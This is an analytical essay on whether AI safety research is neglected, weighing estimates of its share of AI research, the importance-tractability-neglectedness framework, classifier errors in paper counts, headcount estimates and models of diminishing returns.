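# Does a small share of AI research mean that AI safety is neglected?

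## What does it mean to call a research field neglected?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most AI research has other aims, chiefly to make the systems more capable, and people who want more safety work often point out how small its share is. In a prominent example, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), twenty-five academics estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. The paper, published in final form in *Science* in May 2024, was addressed to governments, technology companies and public funders, and it asked the companies and funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Before an AI safety summit, the University of Oxford repeated the figure to politicians in its press release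 for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, as a sign that safety research is "seriously lacking".

Journalists and career advisers have made the same argument. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that safety made up 2% of AI research, according to a count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, and said the figure raised questions about public and private priorities. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, has for years told readers that few people work on the worst risks from AI.

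The parent field is the larger field that contains a research area, here usually AI research as a whole. The area's share is its people, papers, money or compute divided by the parent field's total, which includes the area itself. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Some authors prefer the safety-to-capabilities ratio (s/c), which is safety effort divided by capabilities effort. A 3% share equals a ratio of 3 to 97 only if all other AI research counts as capabilities research, and a good deal of it, such as applying an existing model to crop yields, fits neither label well.

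The scope of "safety research" varies by source. Georgetown's researchers included more than work on threats to humanity's survival, while 80,000 Hours has often counted only that work, so the two will use the same term for very different fields.

A share is a plain fraction. "Neglected" is a judgement, and in this debate the word comes with a theory attached.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

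The theory began as advice to philanthropists. In 2012 GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was looking for a systematic way to choose causes. (The project later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving.) Its post from that year, Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection*, listed a shortage of other strong funders among the marks of a good cause. It gave the example of a donor who stayed out of global health because the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities there, and called this reasoning partly valid. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, combined potential impact with underinvestment by other philanthropists. Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, looked for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to the importance of the problem (how much is at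 stake), its tractability (how far more effort would help) and the opportunities around it.

The usual reason for treating low funding as a good sign is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so each added dollar or researcher achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), a research note that the EA Forum's *Neglectedness* credits to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gave a different reason, based on values. Suppose society spends on many things, each with diminishing returns, and shifts its money around until the last dollar does equal good everywhere, by society's own values. A donor who cares about animal suffering ten times as much as society does would then judge that the last dollar spent on animals does ten times as much good as the last dollar spent on anything else. In general, someone who cares K times more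 than society about an outcome should expect about K times the return from working on it, all else equal.

K can't be inferred from a budget. Society may spend little on something because it cares little about it or because more money would achieve little, and only the first reason gives the donor an advantage. The note's argument also covers only opportunities that society is almost willing to fund, since an idea that nobody takes seriously might be arbitrarily bad.

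The version that most people now have in mind is quantitative. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* (the initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness), Owen Cotton-Barratt developed it in late 2014 and 80,000 Hours published it in 2016, with "scale" in place of importance and "solvability" in place of tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the quantity that a donor or a job-seeker wants to know, the good done by one more unit of resources, and splits it into three parts that are easier to estimate. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, writes them out as ratios. Let G be the good done, p the percentage of the problem that gets solved, q the percentage by which resources grow, and n the number of people or dollars added. Then:

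- Scale = G / p
- Solvability = p / q
- Neglectedness = q / n

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel. The percentage solved, p, stands below the line in the first ratio and above it in the second, so it drops out. The growth in resources, q, drops out between the second and the third. What remains is

G / n, the good done per extra person or dollar.

Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem, and solving it completely would save a million lives. Suppose also that doubling the workforce would solve a tenth of the problem, and that smaller increases would solve proportionately less. One more person would increase the workforce by 0.1%, solving 0.01% of the problem and saving 100 lives. If 10,000 people already worked on the problem and the other numbers stayed the same, one more person would save 10 lives.

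The assumption that the other numbers stay fixed matters a lot here. The terms cancel arithmetically for any problem, even one where researchers mostly get in each other's way. Whether a newcomer to a larger field achieves less depends on how solvability changes as the field grows, and critics of the framework have focused on that point.

In this framework, the third ratio alone measures neglectedness. If R people already work on a problem, one more is an increase of 100/R per cent, regardless of the size of the parent field. 80,000 Hours' scoring table also uses absolute amounts, not percentages. A problem gets 6 points if about 1,000 full-time staff work on it or if it receives $100 million a year, and two more points for every tenfold drop. Where staff and money give different scores, the lower one counts.

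### Few compared with what?

In the quantitative framework, "neglected" means having few resources in absolute terms. People also use it to mean having few resources relative to another field, or relative to what the problem needs. A field can easily be neglected in one of these senses but not another, and writers switch between them, often within a paragraph.

For example, in summarising 80,000 Hours' profile of the existential risk from AI, Benjamin Hilton reported under the heading "Neglectedness" that the world spent around $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020 and billions on advancing capabilities. He also estimated that about 300 people worked directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval from around 100 to around 1,500. The $50 million and the 300 people are absolute figures, which enter the formula and would score between 6 and 8 on the organisation's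 own table. The billions are there for contrast and don't enter the formula, so the score would have been the same if companies had spent ten times as much on capabilities that year.

A field's share of researchers gives its absolute size only if the size of the parent field is also known. Suppose 2% of researchers work on safety. In a parent field of 10,000 people, that makes 200 safety researchers, and one more adds 0.5% to their number. In a parent field of a million, it makes 20,000, and one more adds 0.005%, so neglectedness, in the framework's sense, differs a hundredfold. Changes in the share over time can also mislead. If safety and the parent field both triple, the share stays the same, although an extra researcher now adds only a third as much in percentage terms. If the parent field doubles while safety stays the same size, the share halves even though the number of safety researchers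 hasn't changed.

The Georgetown count shows how far the two impressions can diverge on real data. Semafor's headline ran on the 2%. Further down, the same article observed that 30,000 safety papers over five years sounds like a significant number for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on automobile safety anyone wrote before the Model T. Both remarks describe the same pile of papers. (The quip about cars proves little, since it matters a good deal what the papers were about and how dangerous the technology is, but it does show that "2%" and "few" are different claims.)

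The absolute figure also has a weakness, because it depends on where one draws the field's boundary. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to do better in its framework than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. It therefore recommends assessing scale and neglectedness for the same problem. Someone who counts only the researchers working on loss of control over AI should then claim only the benefit of preventing loss of control. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours now says that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that for many other AI risks the number is in the tens. AI safety can look like one field of about a thousand people, or like one field of that size and several much smaller ones, depending partly on how one defines it.

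The remaining sense, few relative to need, is probably what most people mean by "neglected". A neglected child gets less care than a child needs, regardless of how much other children get. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* defines the criterion this way, asking whether a cause already receives *adequate* attention and resources. It gives the example of medical research, where cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times as much annual funding, over $80 billion against $800 million. Cancer research therefore gets about twelve times as much per death. Although $800 million is a lot of money, Coefficient Giving still counts tuberculosis as short of attention because it measures funding relative to deaths, a proxy for the size of the problem.

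Deaths are a crude measure of need, since a disease might kill many people and still offer researchers nothing promising to try, but they can be counted. The harms that most worry AI safety researchers have largely not happened, and estimates of their likelihood vary widely. Hilton guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century was around 10%, and noted that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%. It is even harder to say how much research it would take to remove the risk. Bengio and colleagues want far more research but concede that they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

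A share directly measures only how large safety research is compared with AI research as a whole. Whether safety has few researchers also depends on the size of the whole field, and judging whether it has too few requires an estimate of how many the problem needs, which no count of papers includes.

### What people conclude from a small share

People who cite the figure usually want it to support something further, and what they want varies with the audience.

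Someone choosing a career wants to know whether one more safety researcher would achieve a lot. 80,000 Hours built its framework to help answer that question, and Hilton's answer was yes when he called AI risk possibly the best thing to work on for those well placed to do so. Bengio and colleagues infer more cautiously that more research may make progress, because there has been comparatively little work on many of the open problems in safety. This inference assumes that early work in a field achieves more than later work, and that safety is still at an early enough stage for the difference to be large. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns to work on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically. If so, each doubling of effort yields the same amount of progress, and the good done by one more person is inversely proportional to the number already working on the problem. That number is again an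 absolute one, so someone who knows only safety's share of AI research must first work out how many people that share represents.

Other writers use the figure to say that safety is falling behind. The abstract of the *Science* paper states that "AI safety research is lagging". When an earlier version came out in October 2023, Bengio told reporters that "AI is progressing much faster than the precautions taken" (Insurance Journal, 2023). Jan Brauner, a co-author, complained in the University of Oxford's release that the AI world treats safety and ethics as an afterthought to capabilities. These are claims about relative progress, and the share of research in a single year is a poor guide to that. If ninety-seven researchers work on a hard problem and three on an easy one, the three may finish first. To infer a lag from the small share, one has to assume that the amount of safety work needed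 rises with the amount of capabilities work done, so that s/c, or something close to it, governs how dangerous the resulting systems are.

Calling a field neglected can also mean that resources are badly divided, a complaint suited to the governments, funders and company boards that divide them. The demand that a third of AI research budgets go to safety is one example. Another is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which found that 4% of corporate AI papers tackle high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial uses, and concluded that the companies "severely neglect" the risks of systems in use. On economists' standard account, a funder has divided a budget well when the last dollar in each area does equal good, since otherwise moving a dollar from one area to another would do more. Coefficient Giving uses this principle in its own grantmaking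 and calls it equalizing marginal returns. The principle doesn't imply any particular ratio between budgets, so an area with 2% of the money may deserve 40%, 2% or less. The complaint therefore depends on the premise that moving a dollar or a researcher from the rest of AI research into safety would do more good. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* offers some support for this by citing lawsuits which suggest that the risks in question are already costing companies money, but the lawsuits are evidence about the stakes and would be just as strong if the share were 10%.

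## How large a share of AI research is safety research?

Estimates of safety's share of AI research range from 2% to 15%. The estimates differ partly because they cover different years, and partly because they measure safety as a share of very different parent fields.

### The 2% figure

The best-known figure is 2%, which Semafor reported and attributed to Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). It comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered articles released between 2017 and 2022. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, again about 2% of all AI research. Both counts use a very large database of scholarly articles and include only those with an English title or abstract.

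ETO defines safety research as work "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with minimal harmful side effects in real use. The definition covers alignment with human intentions and the monitoring and control of AI systems, as most people in the field would expect. It also includes explainability, unwanted bias, and robustness to noisy or malicious inputs, so a paper on racial discrimination by a credit-scoring model would count. ETO deliberately made the definition broad to cover whatever a reader might plausibly mean by AI safety.

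However, ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas, arguments about what fairness ought to mean, and most work on privacy. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify, and an article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments would not. Much of the governance work that 80,000 Hours counts as reducing AI risk therefore falls outside ETO's definition, although that definition is otherwise far wider than 80,000 Hours' own. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, described the term "AI safety" as a "fuzzy catch-all".

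The six-year total does not show that safety's share of AI research was rising. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported around 1,800 safety articles in 2017 and over 7,000 in 2022. ETO put the growth over that period at 315%. AI research as a whole grew by 121% in the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety's share must have nearly doubled. If AI research grew steadily, an average of 2% fits a share that rose from about 1.3% to about 2.5%.

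The 2% is also out of date. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the period covered to 2019–2024, and its new country tables can be used to estimate safety's share of AI research worldwide. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000 safety articles in all. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 459,932 AI articles of every kind, which ETO gives as 25% of that total, so there were about 1.84 million AI articles. Safety's share was therefore about 3%. ETO improved its data between editions, which may explain some of the rise from 2%, along with growth in safety research.

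The same tables show a large difference between the two biggest producers. Safety accounts for 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones. Since China produces a quarter of the world's AI articles in this data, it pulls the average down a good deal. But China is also where the share has changed most. Its safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024 and its AI articles by 119%, which means that safety's share there doubled in five years. In the United States the figures were 66% and 35%, for a rise of about a quarter. (ETO misses articles published only in Chinese, so the Chinese figures need more caution than the American ones.)

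These figures count every article equally. In the 2018–2023 data, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16, so a 2% share of articles would be a 3.5% share of citations.

### A steeper rise at the main conferences

Machine learning researchers present much of their most prominent work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that the three accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, meaning misalignment and the risks of frontier systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Only the first class counts as safety here, so the definition excludes a lot of what ETO includes. That class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, spread very unevenly over the years.

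| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row doesn't include NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. Safety's share has been similar at all three conferences, so the missing papers probably won't change the 2026 share much. They may raise it slightly if safety's share is still rising.

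The share rose about 25-fold from the first row to the last. That multiple is sensitive to the small number of papers in 2019, when there were only nine. Five more that year would have reduced it to 16. The increase since 2023 is more reliable because it starts from 101 papers. Over those three years, the share rose more than fivefold, even as the conferences nearly doubled in size.

Most of this increase is probably new safety work, but some may be existing work that now looks like safety work, and the table can't be used to separate the two. Researchers were studying how to fool image classifiers well before 2019, and a language model might well classify such a paper as reliability research. A paper on fooling a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions has a similar subject but looks much more like safety research. The compilers call the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes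 inherently fuzzy. However, relabelling would have to be very widespread to explain a rise of this size.

The conference count also misses much of the field, because safety researchers often publish in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. The count is a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of how much safety research there is.

### Why the two counts differ

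ETO puts safety research at 2% or 3% of AI research, compared with 8.3% at the conferences, even though ETO defines safety research more broadly.

ETO's 2% is lower than the conferences' 8.3% mostly because the figures cover different years, largely the early 2020s for ETO and 2026 for the conferences. From 2019 to 2024, the conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 (1.9%) were on safety. ETO's share for the same years is about 3%, so the broader definition does give the higher figure. The conference share then jumped in 2025 and 2026, which ETO's data do not yet cover.

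ETO also calculates its share from a much broader set of papers, almost sixty times as many as the conferences accepted in 2019–2024. Nearly 200,000 of them, roughly a tenth, apply AI to medicine, for example by training a network to spot tumours. Removing every medical article would raise ETO's safety share only from 3% to about 3.4%, even if none of them was about safety. The share would change substantially only if the set were narrowed much further, to work by people who develop general-purpose systems.

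*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* made a similar cut. It covered generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of 9,439 papers, 1,178 (12.5%) dealt with safety and reliability. The definition was again broad, covering technical and policy research on making models safer or more reliable, both before and after release. A language model also sorted these papers.

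The share was about 15% for the companies and 12% for the universities. Dividing by the row for "all" generative AI papers in the paper's table gives 18% and 13% instead, but the numbers add up to the stated total only if that row excludes the safety papers. These higher figures are therefore ratios of safety papers to other generative AI papers.

Under a broad definition, safety makes up about 3% of all AI research published in English, and 12.5% of generative AI research at eleven leading institutions. Neither is the correct share in general. The narrower field is better for a complaint about the priorities of the companies building the most capable systems, because research on topics such as tumour detection is irrelevant to that complaint. A government deciding how to divide a national AI research budget may well want the wider field. Citing the smaller number because it is smaller is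 harder to defend, particularly in an argument about companies that contribute only a little to ETO's 1.84 million articles.

### How sorting errors distort a small share

Nobody can read 1.84 million articles, so every large count relies on software to pick out the safety papers. When safety papers are rare, even a good classifier can produce a badly wrong count.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 AI papers, or 2%, are about safety, and that a classifier finds 90% of the safety papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 180 safety papers and 98 of the 9,800 other papers. The measured share of safety papers is then 2.8%, and 35% of the flagged papers aren't about safety.

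The distortion shrinks as the share grows. If 8% of the papers were about safety, the same classifier would flag 720 papers correctly and 92 wrongly, for a measured share of 8.1%. A true fourfold rise from 2% to 8% would look like a rise of less than threefold. Such false alarms make a small field look larger than it is and make its growth look slower.

ETO's *Documentation* reports how its classifier did on articles that staff had labelled by hand. The classifier found 79.8% of the safety articles, and 73.1% of the articles it flagged were about safety. If these rates hold for all the articles, the safety articles it missed and the other articles it wrongly flagged almost cancel out. About 33,000 of the 45,000 flagged articles would be about safety, and since those would be only four-fifths of all the safety articles, the true number would be about 41,000.

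However, ETO gathered the test articles partly from safety-related conferences and workshops, so they were not a random sample of AI research. Its published scores imply that about 31% of them were on safety, ten times the share in the whole database. The scores also imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the test articles that were not on safety. That error rate must be lower across the whole database, where the classifier flags only about 3% of articles. Presumably the test set contained many articles that resembled safety research, and ordinary AI articles are easier to rule out.

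The test doesn't show how often the classifier wrongly flags an ordinary AI article, and even a low rate would change the estimate considerably. Suppose the measured share is 3% and the classifier finds 80% of the safety papers. The true share would be 3.8% if the classifier wrongly flags no other papers, 2.5% if it wrongly flags 1% of them, and 1.3% if it wrongly flags 2%. ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

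People also disagree about the labels. When a second researcher independently labelled 256 of ETO's articles, the two labels matched in 75% of cases. These articles were again chosen as possible safety papers, so they included many hard cases. Still, a better classifier would only match one researcher's labels more closely, without removing the disagreement between researchers.

False positives are less of a concern for the conference count, at least in its early years. The language model flagged only nine of 2,701 papers in 2019, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly flagged just 0.3% of that year's papers. That error rate may have risen since, because ordinary papers on language models now often discuss alignment or harmful outputs, but it would have to have risen more than twentyfold to account for the whole increase in the measured share, which reached 8.3% in 2026.

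### What AI companies publish

Frontier AI companies matter more to the debate than their paper counts suggest, and their publications are a poor record of what they work on. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to measure safety's share of research at three of them. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, then fitted a trend for each company.

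Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic surprised him, given its reputation as the company most concerned with safety. He cautioned that the numbers were small, that the uncertainty ranges for the companies overlapped or nearly did, and that a front-page blog post is not equivalent to an entry in an index of papers. Anthropic's capabilities staff might simply have started to publicise more of their work.

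When Finke posted the study to a discussion forum, readers found two larger problems. He had not searched the separate alignment site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. The companies also publish very little of the research that makes their leading models more capable, though they are often willing to publish safety work. One reader argued that the useful figure is safety's share of the work on frontier language models, which can't be calculated from public data because so little of that work is public. On this view, Google DeepMind's low share partly reflects its many publications in the natural sciences, which the company has no commercial reason to hold back.

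This objection seems right to me in its main point, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters.

If a company completes 100 research projects in a year, ten of them on safety, and publishes all ten and half of the rest, safety makes up 18% of its publications. If it instead publishes only a tenth of the rest, safety's share rises to 53%, even though the company has done no more safety research. A rising share of publications can therefore mean more safety work or more secrecy about other research.

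The same doubt applies to the 15% for companies in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which notes that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. In the other direction, Semafor noted that the companies would argue that safety is built into their ordinary work, in which case counting papers with "safety" in the title would understate how much safety research they do. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without internal records.

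### Counting people and money

Headcounts can include people whose work is unpublished, but someone has to decide who counts as a safety researcher. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person employed full time.

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 full-time equivalents to 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of them did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. Hilton said the increase reflected a better estimate, not growth in the field. The estimate excludes people still training for the field and work on other AI harms that might reduce existential risk only indirectly.

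The 400 is an average of three estimates that don't agree very well. For technical research, a database of organisations gave a mean of 196 FTE, a list of organisations by Stephen McAleese gave 267, and a method that also estimated the relevant share of academic computer science gave 580. Hilton took their geometric mean, which is about 310. Much of the uncertainty is thus about how many university researchers to include. He spent around two days on the estimate and thought that more work was unlikely to change anyone's decision, since the field would be very small at either 300 or 400.

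An estimate from September 2025 put the number of people working on AI safety at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE), with about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. Its author listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations and estimated the number of staff at each largely from its website. On these figures, the number of technical staff had been growing by 21% a year. The list has flaws. For example, one organisation appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. A researcher at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 FTE thought that perhaps a quarter of the institute's work was relevant. Another reader made a more serious criticism, that the method counts only people at AI safety organisations and so misses academics who work on safety but do not call it that.

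The publication data support that criticism. ETO's 56,000 safety articles come to more than 9,000 a year, so 600 people would each have to write more than fifteen a year. Even at the three conferences, where safety was defined more narrowly, only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The paper counts include anyone who writes on the subject, not only the community of specialists that the headcounts describe.

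The 2025 figure may also be too low by now. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Most fellowships are temporary and not every fellow stays in the field, so this doesn't mean 2,000 new researchers. But if each fellow worked for three months, they would supply 500 to 600 FTE over the year, about as much as the whole technical field in the 2025 estimate.

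These headcounts can't be converted into a share because there is no sound estimate of the number of capabilities researchers. Making one would require deciding whether to count engineers who keep training runs going and academics who improve methods that companies later adopt. Companies would also have to disclose how their staff divide their time. A group of 600 technical safety researchers would be 2% of an AI research field of 30,000 people, but only 0.2% of a field of 300,000.

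Estimates of spending are worse. The usual starting point is Hilton's figure for 2020 of around $50 million spent on reducing the worst risks from AI, and no sound estimate seems to have replaced it. It is certainly too old to use for the present. More than 50 of the 70 entries on the 2025 list of technical organisations date from 2021 or later, including the British government's AI Security Institute, which has 50 technical staff according to the list. A current total would also have to include what AI companies spend on salaries and computing power for safety, and the companies would need to separate that from the cost of making a product that works.

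## Does an extra researcher achieve more in a small field?

The usual argument for joining a small field starts from diminishing returns and takes two lines of algebra. Let R be the number of researchers in a field and P the progress they make. If progress grows with the logarithm of R, then

P = a ln R + b,

where a and b are constants for that field. Each doubling of R adds a ln 2, or about 0.69a. One more researcher adds the slope of the curve, which is

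dP/dR = a / R.

So a newcomer to a field of 10,000 achieves a tenth of what the same person would achieve in a field of 1,000, if *a* is the same in both. The constant *a* measures how much good a given percentage increase in effort does, which in 80,000 Hours' framework is scale multiplied by solvability.

### Why the returns might be logarithmic

The logarithmic curve is one of many that show diminishing returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed the quantitative framework, gives the fullest argument for it. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) proposes it for any area with many dissimilar problems, such as a research field. He called it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, meaning that it is a good first approximation.

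A field might have ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take ten years each, and ten that take a hundred, with the hard problems as valuable on average as the easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions take 10 researcher-years, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch does the same amount of good but takes ten times as much work as the one before, so the total good done grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work.

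Real researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried two extremes. In the first, researchers know everything and always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost. In the second, they know nothing and work on all the problems at once. Returns were roughly logarithmic in both cases, but they diminished more slowly in the second. There, with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of work cut the value of one more unit by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 for logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He doubted that this slower decline matters much in practice, because it arises when the model's researchers run out of problems and concentrate on those left, whereas real fields tend to take on more questions as they grow.

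The history of science provides some evidence for logarithmic returns. Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt found the same pattern in American drug approvals, though he conceded that it may not be entirely due to easy opportunities running out. None of this evidence is about AI safety, and Rescher's claim depends on a judgement about which discoveries are first-rate.

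He takes the logarithm of all the work ever done in the field, which can differ a lot between fields with the same headcount. A field that has employed 1,000 people for thirty years has accumulated 30,000 researcher-years of work. A field that reached 1,000 people by growing 21% a year, the growth rate of technical safety staff in the 2025 headcount, has accumulated fewer than 6,000. An extra researcher-year increases the younger field's total by a percentage about five times as large. Comparing headcounts therefore makes a young, fast-growing field look more crowded, relative to an old one, than it is.

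Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to fail at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If P = c√R, where c is another constant, one more researcher adds c/(2√R), which falls more slowly as the field grows than it would under a logarithmic relation. The table gives the value of one more researcher as a multiple of the value in a field of 1,000.

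| Researchers in the field | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If their methods were comparable, the headcounts of 2023 and 2025 would suggest that AI safety grew from 400 people to 1,100. After that growth, an extra researcher would achieve 36% as much as before with logarithmic returns and 60% as much with square-root returns. Safety research is young, which favours square-root returns, but Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether counting first-rate contributors is a good way to measure progress.

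### The parent field is missing from the formula

Neither curve depends on the size of the parent field. If two research areas each have 1,000 people and the same constant a, one more researcher adds a/1,000 in both, even if one area is 10% of a parent field of 10,000 and the other is 1% of a parent field of 100,000. The area's share of its parent field doesn't affect what the extra researcher achieves under these curves, or under any other curve that depends on R alone.

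The share is still useful for ranking areas within one parent field at one time. All areas of AI research have the same denominator, so an area with a smaller share also has fewer people. The share is less reliable for comparing AI safety with malaria research, or AI safety today with AI safety in 2019, because the denominators differ.

Perhaps the formula leaves out something that it ought to include. A larger parent field might, for instance, be a sign that the problem needs more work. If ten times as many people build AI systems, making those systems safe might take ten times as much effort. Let W be the effort needed, and let progress depend on R relative to W:

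P = a ln(R/W) + b = a ln R − a ln W + b.

A larger W lowers the whole curve but doesn't change its slope. The world is worse off because researchers have solved less of the problem, but one more researcher still adds a/R. With square-root returns, an extra researcher adds less when W is larger, because the same contribution is a smaller share of the task.

The result is different if a larger parent field creates more safety problems. Suppose that every 1,000 AI researchers produce one new kind of system, that each kind needs its own safety research, and that each would do about the same harm if it failed. If the parent field were ten times as large, there would be ten times as many safety problems, and a safety field of the same size would have a tenth as many people on each. With logarithmic returns on each problem, an extra safety researcher would then achieve ten times as much, so the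 marginal value is inversely proportional to safety's share of AI research.

That story fits some of the work in Georgetown's broad count of safety papers. Each new diagnostic tool can harm its own patients, and someone has to check it. The story fits loss of control over AI much less well. A few companies build the systems that cause most of that worry, so another thousand papers on tumour detection add little to the problem, and an existential catastrophe could happen only once however many systems might cause it. (Models in which safety research has to keep up with capabilities research also make the ratio matter, but they rest on a claim about what makes AI dangerous, which diminishing returns can't supply.)

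A large parent field also contains more people who could switch to safety, which matters to anyone who runs a training programme. If 1% of AI researchers outside safety switched, a safety field of 1,000 would gain 90 people from a parent field of 10,000 and 990 from a parent field of 100,000.

For the newcomer, though, a large pool of potential recruits is if anything a reason to expect less impact. Cotton-Barratt points out that if nobody does a piece of research now, somebody will probably do it later, so much of the value of doing it now comes from having the result sooner. An extra researcher-year adds 0.02% to a field that has accumulated 5,000, but only 0.002% once the total reaches 50,000, and by then the field is barely ahead of where it would have been without it. The more people are about to switch into the field, the sooner it reaches that total. This may matter less to someone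 who expects dangerous systems within a few years, because on that view early progress matters most.

According to the argument from values in 80,000 Hours' 2014 research note, someone who cares much more than society about an outcome should expect a better return from working on it. This would apply to AI safety if its small share of AI research showed how far society has overlooked the problem, but that share is an odd measure of society's concern. If hospitals buy more diagnostic software and AI research doubles as a result, safety's share halves, although nobody has become less worried about AI risk. Safety spending as a share of all research spending, or of national income, would track concern more closely, but it wouldn't explain why society spends so little.

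The parent field does properly enter one calculation. A funder who can move a researcher from capabilities to safety needs to compare the marginal values of the two. Let s and c be the numbers of safety and capabilities researchers, a the constant for safety and m the constant for capabilities. If both have logarithmic returns, a researcher in safety is worth

(a/m) × (c/s)

times as much as a researcher in capabilities. At a ratio of 3 to 97, c/s is about 32. The move then does good unless a 1% increase in capabilities research is worth over 32 times as much as a 1% increase in safety research. The small share therefore has some bearing on how to divide a budget, but only alongside an estimate of a/m. People disagree about even the sign of that number, since some think that faster progress in capabilities does net harm.

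### Problems with other returns curves

All of this assumes that fields differ mainly in size. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, objects that they also differ in how quickly their returns diminish. The value of adding resources depends on whether they would fund promising work. A headcount is easier to obtain but is only a proxy for this, and Oesterheld thinks it is difficult to infer one from the other because returns curves vary in both scale and shape.

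*Against neglectedness* compares building a robust system of global governance with eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Global governance involves far more work, so its easy tasks should last much longer. A thousand people might finish the easy work on schistosomiasis but hardly reduce the amount left in global governance. In the comments under the essay, someone from 80,000 Hours said that the organisation had considered many of these issues when it worked on the framework. The commenter thought that they probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing the order, and said that the organisation's overall judgement already puts the gap lower than its scores imply.

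*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a self-described unpolished draft from October 2025, defends the framework more formally. It treats the framework's three ratios as derivatives, so multiplying them applies the chain rule from calculus. That rule holds for any smooth curve, including one that rises steeply before it flattens, so on this reading the framework doesn't assume diminishing returns.

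This defence of the equation is sound, but it makes the headcount much less useful. Under square-root returns, a field ten times as large has a tenth of the neglectedness score but about 3.2 times the solvability, so the marginal value falls only by a factor of 3.2. Anyone who scores solvability without considering the field's size will overestimate this fall. The marginal value falls exactly tenfold only if solvability stays the same as the field grows, which is again the assumption of logarithmic returns.

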